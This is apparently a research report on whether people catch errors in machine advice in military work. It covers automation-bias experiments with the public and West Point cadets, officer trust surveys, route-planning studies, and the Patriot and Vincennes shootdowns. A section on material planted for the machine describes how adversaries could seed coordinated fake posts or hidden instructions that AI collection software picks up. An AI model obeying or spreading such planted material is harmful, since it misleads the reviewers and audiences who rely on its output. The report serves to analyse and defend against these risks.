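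Such a plan hardly depends on accuracy. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Generative propaganda*, interviewed people who work against influence campaigns in Taiwan. The interviewees saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common a narrative appears to be. A dull or mistaken comment may serve that purpose nearly as well as a good one, though a comment that begins with the model's reply to its user would expose the account. It is unclear how well the method works. In *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns*, Oxford Analytica judged in 2025 that the impact of China's information operations had so far been limited.

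OpenAI can also test review in a better way than counting slips, because it holds the drafts its models produced and can compare them with the matching posts it finds online. Counting how many drafts the operators published unchanged, corrected or never used would give a first measure of what they did with the machine's work. It would still not distinguish an operator who read a draft and liked it from one who pasted it unread.

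## Aircraft identification experiments with the public and West Point cadets

Nobody can tell from a published post whether the operator agreed with the machine's draft or never read it. An experimenter can get better evidence by asking people for their own answer, then showing them the machine's advice and recording whether they change their answer. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn used this method in two studies that asked people to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They first tested members of the public in nine countries and later, with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy, tested cadets at West Point.

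### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

Participants first learned to sort aircraft by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and found out at once whether each answer was right. They then completed ten rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds to decide and could see only part of the aircraft. In the first five rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer from a guide. In the last five, the researchers completely covered one of the three features, so participants could not check the answer by eye.

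After each answer, participants received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers said this teammate either had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the job or was still going through both. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and could keep or change it. In about one round in nine, they learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

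The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right. Two kinds of adviser, two descriptions, and right or wrong advice made eight conditions, and rounds without advice made a ninth. If all nine came up equally often, as the published averages suggest, the advice was wrong about half the time, and a well-tested adviser was no more accurate than a poorly tested one. With only two possible answers, such advice was no more useful than a coin toss. Participants had little chance of discovering this, since the researchers describe giving feedback only in the practice rounds.

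### How reliance varied with knowledge of AI

The first study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), included 9,000 adults, about a thousand each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples represented only people in cities. Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time.

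Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it most because they overestimate how well they understand it, and people who know a lot to have learned when to check it. They based this theory on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject are the most overconfident about it. To test the theory, they gave each participant an "AI background" score that combined a two-question quiz, general familiarity with AI, and experience of programming and of using AI products.

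The researchers' statistical model produced the expected curve. It predicts that people with the lowest background score switch their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a mid-range score and 16% for those with the highest. The quiz, familiarity and experience each gave a similar curve when the researchers analysed them separately. Familiarity had the highest peak, with switching rising from 19% to 29% and then falling to 22%.

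The evidence for the fall at the end is weaker than the evidence for the rise. Three quarters of the participants had a background score below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so few knew enough to show what happens at the top of the scale. The published coefficients seem to give 16% only for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the survey was 0.86. At that score they give between 19% and 20%, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted switching rates also fall after peaking near the average score, so the decline is probably real, but it is likely to be smaller than the drop from 25% to 16%.

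The curve also shows reliance, which is different from automation bias. Someone who switches from a wrong answer to the algorithm's correct one has relied on the algorithm and benefited. Because the advice was right half the time, a high switching rate could mean more corrections, more mistakes or both.

Another result in the study is more useful for judging whether knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often participants who had done badly during practice reached the right answer by changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. Those with little AI background did so only about half the time, which is what anyone would achieve by following the advice blindly. Those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time, which suggests they were better at choosing when to follow the advice, even though they had also been poor at recognising aircraft during practice.

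How often people changed their answers after AI advice also varied with their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. The perfect scorers switched about 20% of the time when the researchers described the algorithm as well tested and 16% when they did not. Those who had done badly in practice switched at about the same rate under either description. Only the half of participants who trusted AI more in general responded much to the information about testing.

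Most participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would have averaged 2.5. The practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit, so the timed rounds are unlikely to have been easier. Each participant had a guide and, in the easier rounds, a sufficient view of the aircraft, so in principle they had the contrary evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues require for automation bias. But someone who cannot use the guide has almost as little reason to reject the advice as an officer with a leaflet in a language he cannot read.

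### What the cadets did

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point in May 2025. They compared 236 cadets with the 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

Kahn and colleagues started with two opposing predictions. Cadets might rely on the algorithm more than the public because military life rewards quick decisions, because they know how easily people err under pressure, or because few officers understand AI well enough to see its risks. Or they might rely on it less because West Point teaches every cadet something about AI and military decision-making, and because they expect to use such systems in combat. Kahn and colleagues also predicted that cadets would reject good advice less often than the public, whichever prediction proved true.

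The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm. They recorded automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong recommendation, and algorithm aversion when a participant did not switch to a right one. The table gives their counts and percentages. The rates marked as estimates assume that half of the advice was wrong.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
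| Trials counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias: number of trials | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Algorithm aversion: number of trials | 718 | 229 |
| Share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of trials with right advice (estimate) | 90% | 89% |

The cadets made the automation-bias error less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups, which gave rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about twice the 3.9% and 9.0% in the table because the regression leaves out trials with no wrong advice to follow, which make up about half of the trials behind the table's figures. The higher figures are therefore the relevant ones for what happens when a machine makes a mistake.

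The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The regression accounts for each person giving several answers, and its margins of error, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 mistakes, so its exact size is uncertain.

### The trouble with counting aversion

Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often than they switched to incorrect advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to follow the algorithm when it was right. Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel also found algorithm aversion where many people had feared automation bias, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

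The count of aversion in the aircraft experiment is probably too high. If half the advice was right, the figures imply that both cadets and the public rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. This is hard to believe of people who said they were interested in using AI in their daily lives. More likely, many of them already had the right answer. If a cadet identifies an aircraft as hostile and the algorithm agrees, he has no reason to switch, but a count based on switching could record him as averse.

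Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only the trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, which would have excluded this cadet. However, they appear not to have applied this filter. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and advice from an algorithm in four of nine conditions, about 1,560 trials should have included AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. For the 236 cadets, the figure is about 524. The published totals are close to these, at 1,592 and 516. Since the advice was random, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, so the filter should have left about half as many trials.

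If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, then by a rough calculation they already agreed with the algorithm in about 199 of the 258 trials where its advice was right. In the other 59, the algorithm could have corrected them, and they accepted the correction 29 times. They would therefore have rejected about half of the useful advice, rather than nine tenths. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52% during practice, implies that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, which makes little sense. Their first answers were probably better than their practice scores, or the coding differed from the published description. The claim that aversion was the more common error remains doubtful until the researchers publish a count that separates agreement from rejection.

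The same problem affects the low rate of automation bias. Cadets switched to wrong advice only 8% of the time, but they may have caught less than 92% of it, because the count may include cadets whose first answer was also wrong and who kept it when the algorithm agreed. If so, and using the practice scores again, they would have ended with the right answer in about 69% of the trials with wrong advice, which is closer to a catch rate. Similarly, a bad leaflet can go out without the approving officer relying too much on the machine, if he independently had the same bad idea.

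The word "aversion" is also misleading because it implies that the algorithm was worth following. It was right half the time on a question with two possible answers, so ignoring every recommendation would not have reduced a person's accuracy on average.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but they say they cannot prove it and leave the cause for later research. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless treats the cadets' result as proof that training works. It also describes the adviser as a chatbot, although participants saw only a one-word verdict on each aircraft and a line about how well tested the adviser was. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

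The experiment compared West Point cadets with members of the public who had not attended West Point, so any difference between the two groups could explain differences in their results. It did not test the effect of training, because Kahn and colleagues did not compare cadets before and after a course on AI, or cadets who had taken one with those who had not.

Skill is the most obvious rival explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. A cadet who can see that an aircraft is hostile can dismiss an algorithm that calls it friendly without knowing anything about AI. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores in the regression, which counts against this explanation. But five questions with two possible answers each are a poor measure of skill, since someone guessing at random has a 50% chance of getting at least three right. Adjusting for practice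 scores therefore removes only part of the difference in skill.

Differences in effort may also have affected the results. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered, completing the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. Those who ignored the email may have been less interested in AI or less conscientious. The public took part through polling companies, and online surveys attract some people who click without reading. People who click at random will change their answers half the time whatever the algorithm recommends, which would add to the public's errors. Practice scores so close to chance may mean that people were unable to do the task or were not trying.

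The public answered the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots and their mistakes had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is right about the pictures, but the experiment also depends on how people interpret the label "AI algorithm", and cadets who had seen a chatbot invent a reference may have interpreted it differently. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one selective American academy. Comparing the cadets with other American students surveyed in 2025 would have largely addressed both problems.

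If teaching about AI were the cause, people who know more about AI should make fewer errors. The cadets' average score on the AI quiz was nearly twice that of the public, but in the regression, AI background had no significant effect on automation bias once the researchers had accounted for who was a cadet. A linear test like this one could miss a curve that rises and then falls, and Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets start further along the curve from the earlier study. But the cadets' average background score was 0.41, and by the earlier study's coefficients, reliance peaks at about 0.42. The comparison is loose because the researchers weighted the score slightly differently in the two studies, but it gives no reason to expect cadets to rely on AI less.

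The cadets may just have been reluctant to change their answers, whoever advised them. Across all the rounds with advice, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets switched 6.5% of the time after advice from an algorithm and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. The public switched 12.1% and 11.1% of the time, respectively. The difference between the two kinds of adviser was not statistically significant in either group. Because the cadets were about as cautious with advice from a person as with advice from a machine, it seems unlikely that their caution came from learning about AI. The paper's descriptive tables put overall switching about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the two sets of figures should not be compared with each other.

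The cadets failed to switch to right advice about as often as the public, even though they probably needed correcting less often. Stubbornness alone would have made them worse at accepting right advice. So they do seem to have used advice better than the public, though it is unclear why.

Kahn and colleagues find further evidence of good judgement in how the cadets responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. The researchers call the cadets' pattern justified confidence, meaning that they trusted an adviser more when they had better grounds to. This habit is sensible if the description is accurate, but in this experiment both advisers were right equally often, so the cadets who believed the description gained nothing. An officer who receives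 drafting software marked "extensively tested" is in a similar position unless he knows what the tests were. RAND found that the Pentagon has no standard criteria for assessing such tools, so for now the phrase could refer to almost any kind of testing.

Horowitz and Kahn had earlier defended surveying the public by arguing that there was no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to perform differently. The cadets performed differently even though they do not yet do such work. Results from the public, including those in most of the studies of chatbots and puzzles, may therefore understate how well military reviewers perform. But a tired sergeant in a psychological operations detachment also differs from a young volunteer at West Point, and nobody has shown whether the sergeant is more like the cadets or the public.

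### From aircraft to leaflets

A reviewer can check parts of a leaflet much as participants could check an aircraft in the easier rounds. If the surrender leaflet tells conscripts to cross at the northern bridge, he can compare the text with a map and the commander's order, as participants could use a guide to wings and tails. The cadets' results give some reason to hope that a reviewer who knows how to read the map will trust it over the software, but less reason to hope so if he finds the map confusing.

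A reviewer with no linguist is in a position closer to that of participants in the last five rounds, who could not see one feature. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their count of errors, so there is no error rate for the situation in which a message reviewer most needs help. The earlier survey gives only a hint, because participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds, when they had less evidence of their own, but could not know whether switching would help.

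The participants also had to give their own answer before seeing the adviser's, whereas a reviewer normally begins with the machine's draft. People dislike abandoning an answer they have already given, so the experiment may understate how far they would follow a machine's recommendation if they saw it first. An officer who had already written down which conscripts to address, and why, would notice if the software chose others. Without that record, he could compare the software's choices only with his general impression of the garrison.

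Useful software would also be wrong much less often than the algorithm in these experiments, which may make its reviewer less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A cadet who resisted an algorithm on his third aircraft might not resist drafting software that had been right about the last three hundred leaflets. No participant in either study worked with the adviser for more than ten rounds, and the cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey.

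Rejecting advice took the participants no extra work, because they only had to click the other answer. An officer who rejects a leaflet has to find somebody to write another, perhaps by nightfall. His commander may also have told him to approve the software's drafts unless he sees something seriously wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them rather than with the individual operator. An earlier paper, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), looked for causes of automation bias in system design and organisations as well as in users. The aircraft experiments mainly tested users, each of whom worked alone with the same simple screen.

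The experiments also did not test errors of omission, such as overlooking a hostile aircraft because the algorithm failed to flag it. Participants always gave their own answer before receiving advice, and in rounds without advice they could not change that answer. Errors of omission may be the more common danger in message review if the software also screens drafts, and the cadets' 8% cannot be used to estimate how often they would happen.

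The design could easily be adapted to messages. Researchers could give psychological operations soldiers a leaflet, a map and some prisoner reports, ask them whether each claim in the leaflet is true, and then show them a machine's verdict that is wrong in a few known places. This would show how often trained reviewers stick to the evidence, and researchers could vary the number of errors to see whether a machine's good record makes them careless. The design could not test whether soldiers rightly reject a leaflet that threatens the conscripts' families, because there would be no correct answer to score against.

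## Studies of officers and intelligence analysts using machine advice

Researchers know more about what officers think of military AI than about how well they check its output. Kahn and colleagues, who recorded whether West Point cadets changed their answers, describe behavioural research on automation bias in military settings as limited. The studies of more senior officers described below are attitude surveys. They can show which systems officers want, but not how carefully officers would review the output, since an officer who says he distrusts drafting software may still sign whatever it drafts when he is tired.

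Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023), in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, distinguish questionnaires about trust from measures of behaviour. Behavioural measures, unlike questionnaires, record how often people adopt a machine's recommendation and how often they leave the machine alone when it doesn't seem to need them. People who adopt recommendations too readily make errors of commission, and people who leave the machine alone too readily make errors of omission.

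### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like these. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random. The officers saw one description at a time and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the average rating.

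Each officer rated nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian casualties. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, an earlier article by Lushenko on the same survey, reports that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

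The table shows the main effects, converted from the 0-to-1 scale in the paper back to the five-point scale that the officers used.

| Feature | Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 to the highest level | −1.2 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.4 |
| Autonomy | From shared control to full autonomy | −0.4 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.4 |
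| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.3 |
| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.2 |

Civilian casualties mattered far more to the officers than any other factor. Their average rating for fully autonomous systems was about 3.4, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint, although Lushenko stresses how sceptical they were. The officers wanted some regulation, but there is little sign that they cared whose it was. Ratings under international and US regulation were almost identical, despite Lushenko's emphasis on international regulation.

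The officers' opinions seem to have been stable. Lushenko showed them the same description before and after the nine others, and their two answers matched 87% of the time. But the survey asked them to imagine a system rather than use one, and they answered without the fatigue and anxiety of a real crisis.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in leaders' strategic decisions about whether and how to fight. But the officers read about a technology that the Army uses in a war for jobs such as strikes or relaying communications, and his earlier article describes the survey as being about the battlefield. He argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that researchers who disagree repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. The survey is even less direct evidence about message review, because none of the purposes he names involves drafting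 text or recommending an audience.

Officers trusted a system more when people kept some control of it, a result that is still relevant to message review. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". That trust is reasonable if the people in control catch mistakes. But Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI "by proxy", because they have watched others use it. Three signatures on a machine-drafted leaflet could lead the next headquarters to trust the AI in this way, even if no signer checked the leaflet.

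The officers' preference for precision is sensible too, but they knew from each description how precise the system was. A reviewer of leaflets usually has to work this out from the drafts. People also make more automation-bias errors with machines that are consistently accurate, so officers may be least careful when checking the software they would trust most.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

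*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) describes a separate experiment that Lushenko ran at the same colleges that month. Four groups of officers read about an AI system that made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth group read a description without these details, as a baseline. For strategic decisions, trust was 18.8% below the baseline under machine oversight, and human oversight narrowed the gap to 10.5%.

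Lushenko also asked whether the officers supported using each system. They supported machines that direct soldiers in battle significantly more than they trusted those machines. He suggests that officers feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare that goes against their own attitudes. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, he says that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust".

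That explanation is plausible, but supporting something one doesn't trust can also be prudent. One officer may want drafting software because his linguists are overworked, and plan to have someone read every line it writes. Another may distrust the software just as much but approve its drafts anyway because his general is proud of the new system. Both would give the same answers in Lushenko's survey, but they could catch errors at very different rates.

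*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, challenges the common assumption that cadets will readily trust AI in future wars. Kahn and colleagues, summarizing this study and Lushenko's other research, write that some military samples trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". On the podcast, Lushenko draws a more hopeful lesson for commanders, that cadets can be trained to trust and support machines that direct soldiers. Whether such training would be an improvement depends on how good the machines are. Adam Henschke, the third guest, makes this point by distinguishing whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust.

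In November 2023 Lushenko extended the officers' conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a system that misidentifies targets, particularly if it contributed greatly to the mission. A message reviewer with the same attitude would favour a leaflet that seems likely to bring many surrenders even though one of its claims is doubtful.

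This does not contradict the finding that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, because the two surveys involved different cadets and measured different things. A cadet can accept occasional errors from a useful system and still notice when it misidentifies a friendly aircraft as hostile. But a commander should not use his lieutenants' opinions of AI, or their age, to predict whether they will catch errors. Sparrow points out that people who grow up with a technology may become less critical of it than they should be.

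Researchers have also studied attitudes in other armed forces. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports 2023 and 2025 surveys of students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course about how acceptable they found the use of AI in military operations. Lushenko cites a study of senior British officers whose attitudes depended on much the same considerations as those of his American sample. If this agreement holds, it would help allies write common rules, but it is not evidence that the officers would notice an error such as a wrong date in a surrender appeal.

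### Truck routes in place of intelligence collection

Intelligence analysts who plan collection routes weigh distance, the available assets and the priority of each target, and the military is developing software to recommend routes to them. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, tested how well people correct such recommendations. Armstrong and Schlessman worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, but the study recruited its 247 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rather than from among analysts. The participants planned routes for delivery trucks.

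The task still resembles staff work more than a puzzle with one answer does, because participants had to inspect and repair a whole plan. They saw a map, the value of the deliveries in each region, and a plan from a simulated program called a bot. They then chose the routes they thought would earn the most. They did this on four maps, with bots whose plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total. The faulty plans looked plausible, but the researchers designed them so that a careful novice could find the faults.

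Participants trusted the perfect bot significantly more than the worst one, and afterwards tended to rank the more accurate bots higher. Yet their own plans were significantly better with the perfect bot than with any other. Frame and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a bad adviser, say that they distrust it and still do worse because of it. They suggest the cause is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

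The experiment does not establish that bad advice harmed participants, because nobody planned routes without a bot. Participants with the perfect bot could get the highest possible score by changing nothing, while those with the worst bot had to find most of the value themselves. The difference in scores may therefore show only that perfect advice helped. A comparison group working from a blank map would have shown whether bad advice lowered scores.

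The published figures also show that participants did not simply approve what they were given. If they had, their scores would have matched the bots' scores, and the bots' accuracy would have explained all the variation in participants' scores. It explained less than 4% on each of the first two maps and 1% or less on the last two, where it was no longer statistically significant. Trust also fell as the experiment went on, and Frame and colleagues think that people may have come to rely on the bots less.

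The participants' average scores on the four maps ranged from 72.5% to 76.9%, while the four bots averaged 70%. If the researchers scored people and bots in the same way, the participants' edits added only a few points. They probably improved many of the bad plans and spoiled some of the good ones. An officer who alters most of the drafts he receives may be doing the same, and a record that counts only his alterations would make him look diligent whether or not the drafts improved.

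Participants who said they knew more about route planning trusted the bots more and planned worse, and so did those who said they knew more about algorithms. Frame and colleagues suspect misplaced trust. Some participants may also have exaggerated their knowledge or clicked agreeable answers without much thought, which would explain why the two kinds of claimed familiarity were so closely correlated. Either way, a unit should not choose its reviewers by asking who feels comfortable with the software.

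The researchers also tried different explanations of how the bots worked. People found a written description easiest to understand and a flowchart hardest. However, Frame and colleagues report only what people preferred and understood, not whether any explanation helped them find errors.

Frame and colleagues acknowledge that professional analysts might do better, since they know the work and have more reason to care about it. But analysts might also do worse outside the laboratory, because the participants had everything they needed to correct a truck plan on their screens, whereas an analyst who reads that a garrison is short of food cannot check the report against a table.

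### How one interview becomes three documents

An analyst's mistake can reach a surrender leaflet because the specialists who analyse an audience rely heavily on intelligence reports. Suppose a captured cook from the river town tells his interrogator that his company has had no bread since Monday but has plenty of rice, and that he doesn't know what the other companies are eating. The software summarises the interview as "prisoner reports food shortages in garrison". An intelligence officer with sixty summaries to read that morning writes in his assessment that the garrison's rations are running out. The audience analysis, which draws on the assessment, lists hunger as the conscripts' chief grievance. The drafting software then writes a leaflet telling the conscripts that their officers are letting them starve.

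The officer who reviews the leaflet conscientiously looks for evidence and finds a summary, an assessment and an audience analysis that all support the claim. All three documents rely on the same witness, who never said that anybody was starving.

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks a serious shortage is as likely as not, and that a report of one is four times as likely to appear if the shortage is real. A single report then makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent reports would make them 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or more than 98%. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first, the odds are still 4 to 1. A reviewer who treats all three as independent believes he has a one in 65 chance of being wrong, when the chance is really one in five. The true risk is higher still, because this calculation assumes that the summary is a fair account of the interview.

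Staffs made this mistake long before they had computers, but software can make it harder to notice. A language model that rewords a claim for each new document removes the identical phrases that would reveal the copying, and it can also leave out the claim's qualifications. The first summary left out the cook's rice, and care with the later documents would not restore it.

The error can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. *Losing the Loop* (2026), by Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University, warns that a command may judge the effects of its decisions through the same data systems that informed them, so that decisions rest on "internally generated outputs rather than externally verified conditions". If a dozen conscripts cross the river the following week because an officer has beaten one of them, the software may record that the message about hunger worked. The next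 reviewer will then find a fourth document supporting the claim. The paper presents no data, so it is not known how often this happens, but each step requires only that a busy person accept a reasonable-looking summary.

The people along this chain bear different degrees of blame. The intelligence officer could have opened the interview and found the mention of rice in a minute or two, so Jovchevski and colleagues would count his error as weak automation bias. The leaflet's reviewer may work at another headquarters and have no access to the interview. If so, even a more sceptical reviewer could only reread the same three documents.

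He would be better off if every document listed the original reports behind it. He would see the cook's interview cited three times and know that he had only one source. He would still need somebody to read the interview, because the list would not include the detail about the rice.

### Material planted for the machine

An enemy can plant false material for collection software to find. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a special operations leader's broader warning that deception using AI endangers future operations and makes a large conflict more likely. Officials also say that the information environment is much less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make this worse. These statements express concern and do not measure how often such deception succeeds.

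The enemy could exploit the software even if it worked exactly as designed. He would not need to take control of it by hiding instructions in a post for an AI agent to obey. Suppose that the garrison's officers want their attackers to publish something false. They have forty social media accounts mention, in different words and over several days, that the commander has sent his family to safety. The software collects the posts, where the story is widespread, and reports that it is widespread among local people. The audience analysis recommends the story as a theme, and the leaflet repeats it.

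The next morning the commander films himself having breakfast with his wife and children in the town square. The conscripts now know that the leaflet contained a lie about something they could check, so they have less reason to believe its true promise of safe passage. One planted story can therefore make people doubt messages that the reviewer got right.

Human collectors can also fall for a rumour, but a deceiver used to need forty people to write forty convincing posts. A language model can now write them in minutes, and a network of fake news sites such as CopyCop could make the story look as if the press had covered it. A reviewer who searches the internet to verify the claim would find the enemy's articles. They would seem to be independent confirmation because they came from outside his own software, but they came from the same people as the posts.

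The reviewer needs evidence that the enemy did not control, such as a recent photograph of the commander's house or a witness who saw the family leave and can say when. If he can't get any, he can cut the sentence about the family and keep the rest of the leaflet. Rejecting everything that might be planted would also be a mistake, because the enemy could then discredit true reports by making them look planted.

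The planted material could also come from the reviewer's own side. SOCOM wants AI agents that write source material for friendly messages to cite. Another command's software could collect such an article, summarise it and pass it to an analyst as local opinion. The people behind the article would recognise it, but if the campaign is secret, the analyst may not be allowed to know that they exist.

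## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

In 2003, American soldiers operating Patriot missile systems accepted the system's wrong classification of friendly aircraft and fired on them. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though the ship's computer system had correct data on the airliner's altitude and course.

### Two aircraft classified as missiles

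Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its crew of two. On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

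Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. The software had already labelled the Tornado as a missile, and the aircraft sent no reply to show that the label was wrong. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

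The operators' part in the decision to fire depended on the system's mode. In automatic mode, Patriot fires by itself unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, but an operator must order the launch. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic mode the default, according to the 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But the study also reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track.

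Training and Patriot's reputation also encouraged operators to accept the system's recommendations. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot had come out of the 1991 Gulf War with a reputation for success. Operators learned to favour "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". John Hawley, an Army researcher who wrote CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in practice a fully automatic one.

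The Army had a reason for its default, since a crew that hesitates over a real anti-radiation missile may die, and a ballistic missile leaves very little time to think. But the default becomes dangerous when most of the traffic is friendly. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. A battery that tracks 5,000 friendly flights and five enemy missiles would see ten missile labels. Half of those labels would be wrong even though the software is right about 99.9% of friendly flights, so that rate is the wrong basis for trusting a label.

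In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to the Georgetown study, the board found a series of human and machine failures, and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as poorly suited to the mission. These findings make it hard to blame the deaths on a few careless soldiers. An operator could be very good at the Army's drills and still be unprepared to question whether the system had correctly identified a target as a missile.

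It is less clear whether the operators showed automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, because the Georgetown study does not describe what contrary evidence was on their screens. If their screens showed little, the Army had designed an approval step that its soldiers could not perform properly.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the cause in the way the military buys and develops software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the computer lost precision during long continuous operation. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better habits among operators would not have fixed that fault and might not have fixed the classification errors in 2003, although an approval step is supposed to catch errors that engineers miss.

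### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The airliner had left 27 minutes late. It climbed normally and stayed inside its air corridor, which led towards the Vincennes.

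As Flight 655 crossed the coast, an operator entered it in Aegis, the ship's combat system, as "unknown-assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule. About three minutes after take-off, he saw the code 1100 on a separate indicator, in Mode II, a military mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, some of which had just moved to Bandar Abbas. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal network, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens.

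The code almost certainly came from somewhere else. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airfield, but the indicator did not follow a selected track, so it kept reading replies from around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Investigators think that a military aircraft on the ground sent the code and that unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. The tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again after the F-14 report and became convinced that it was an F-14, even though he received only a reply in Mode III, the mode that airliners use.

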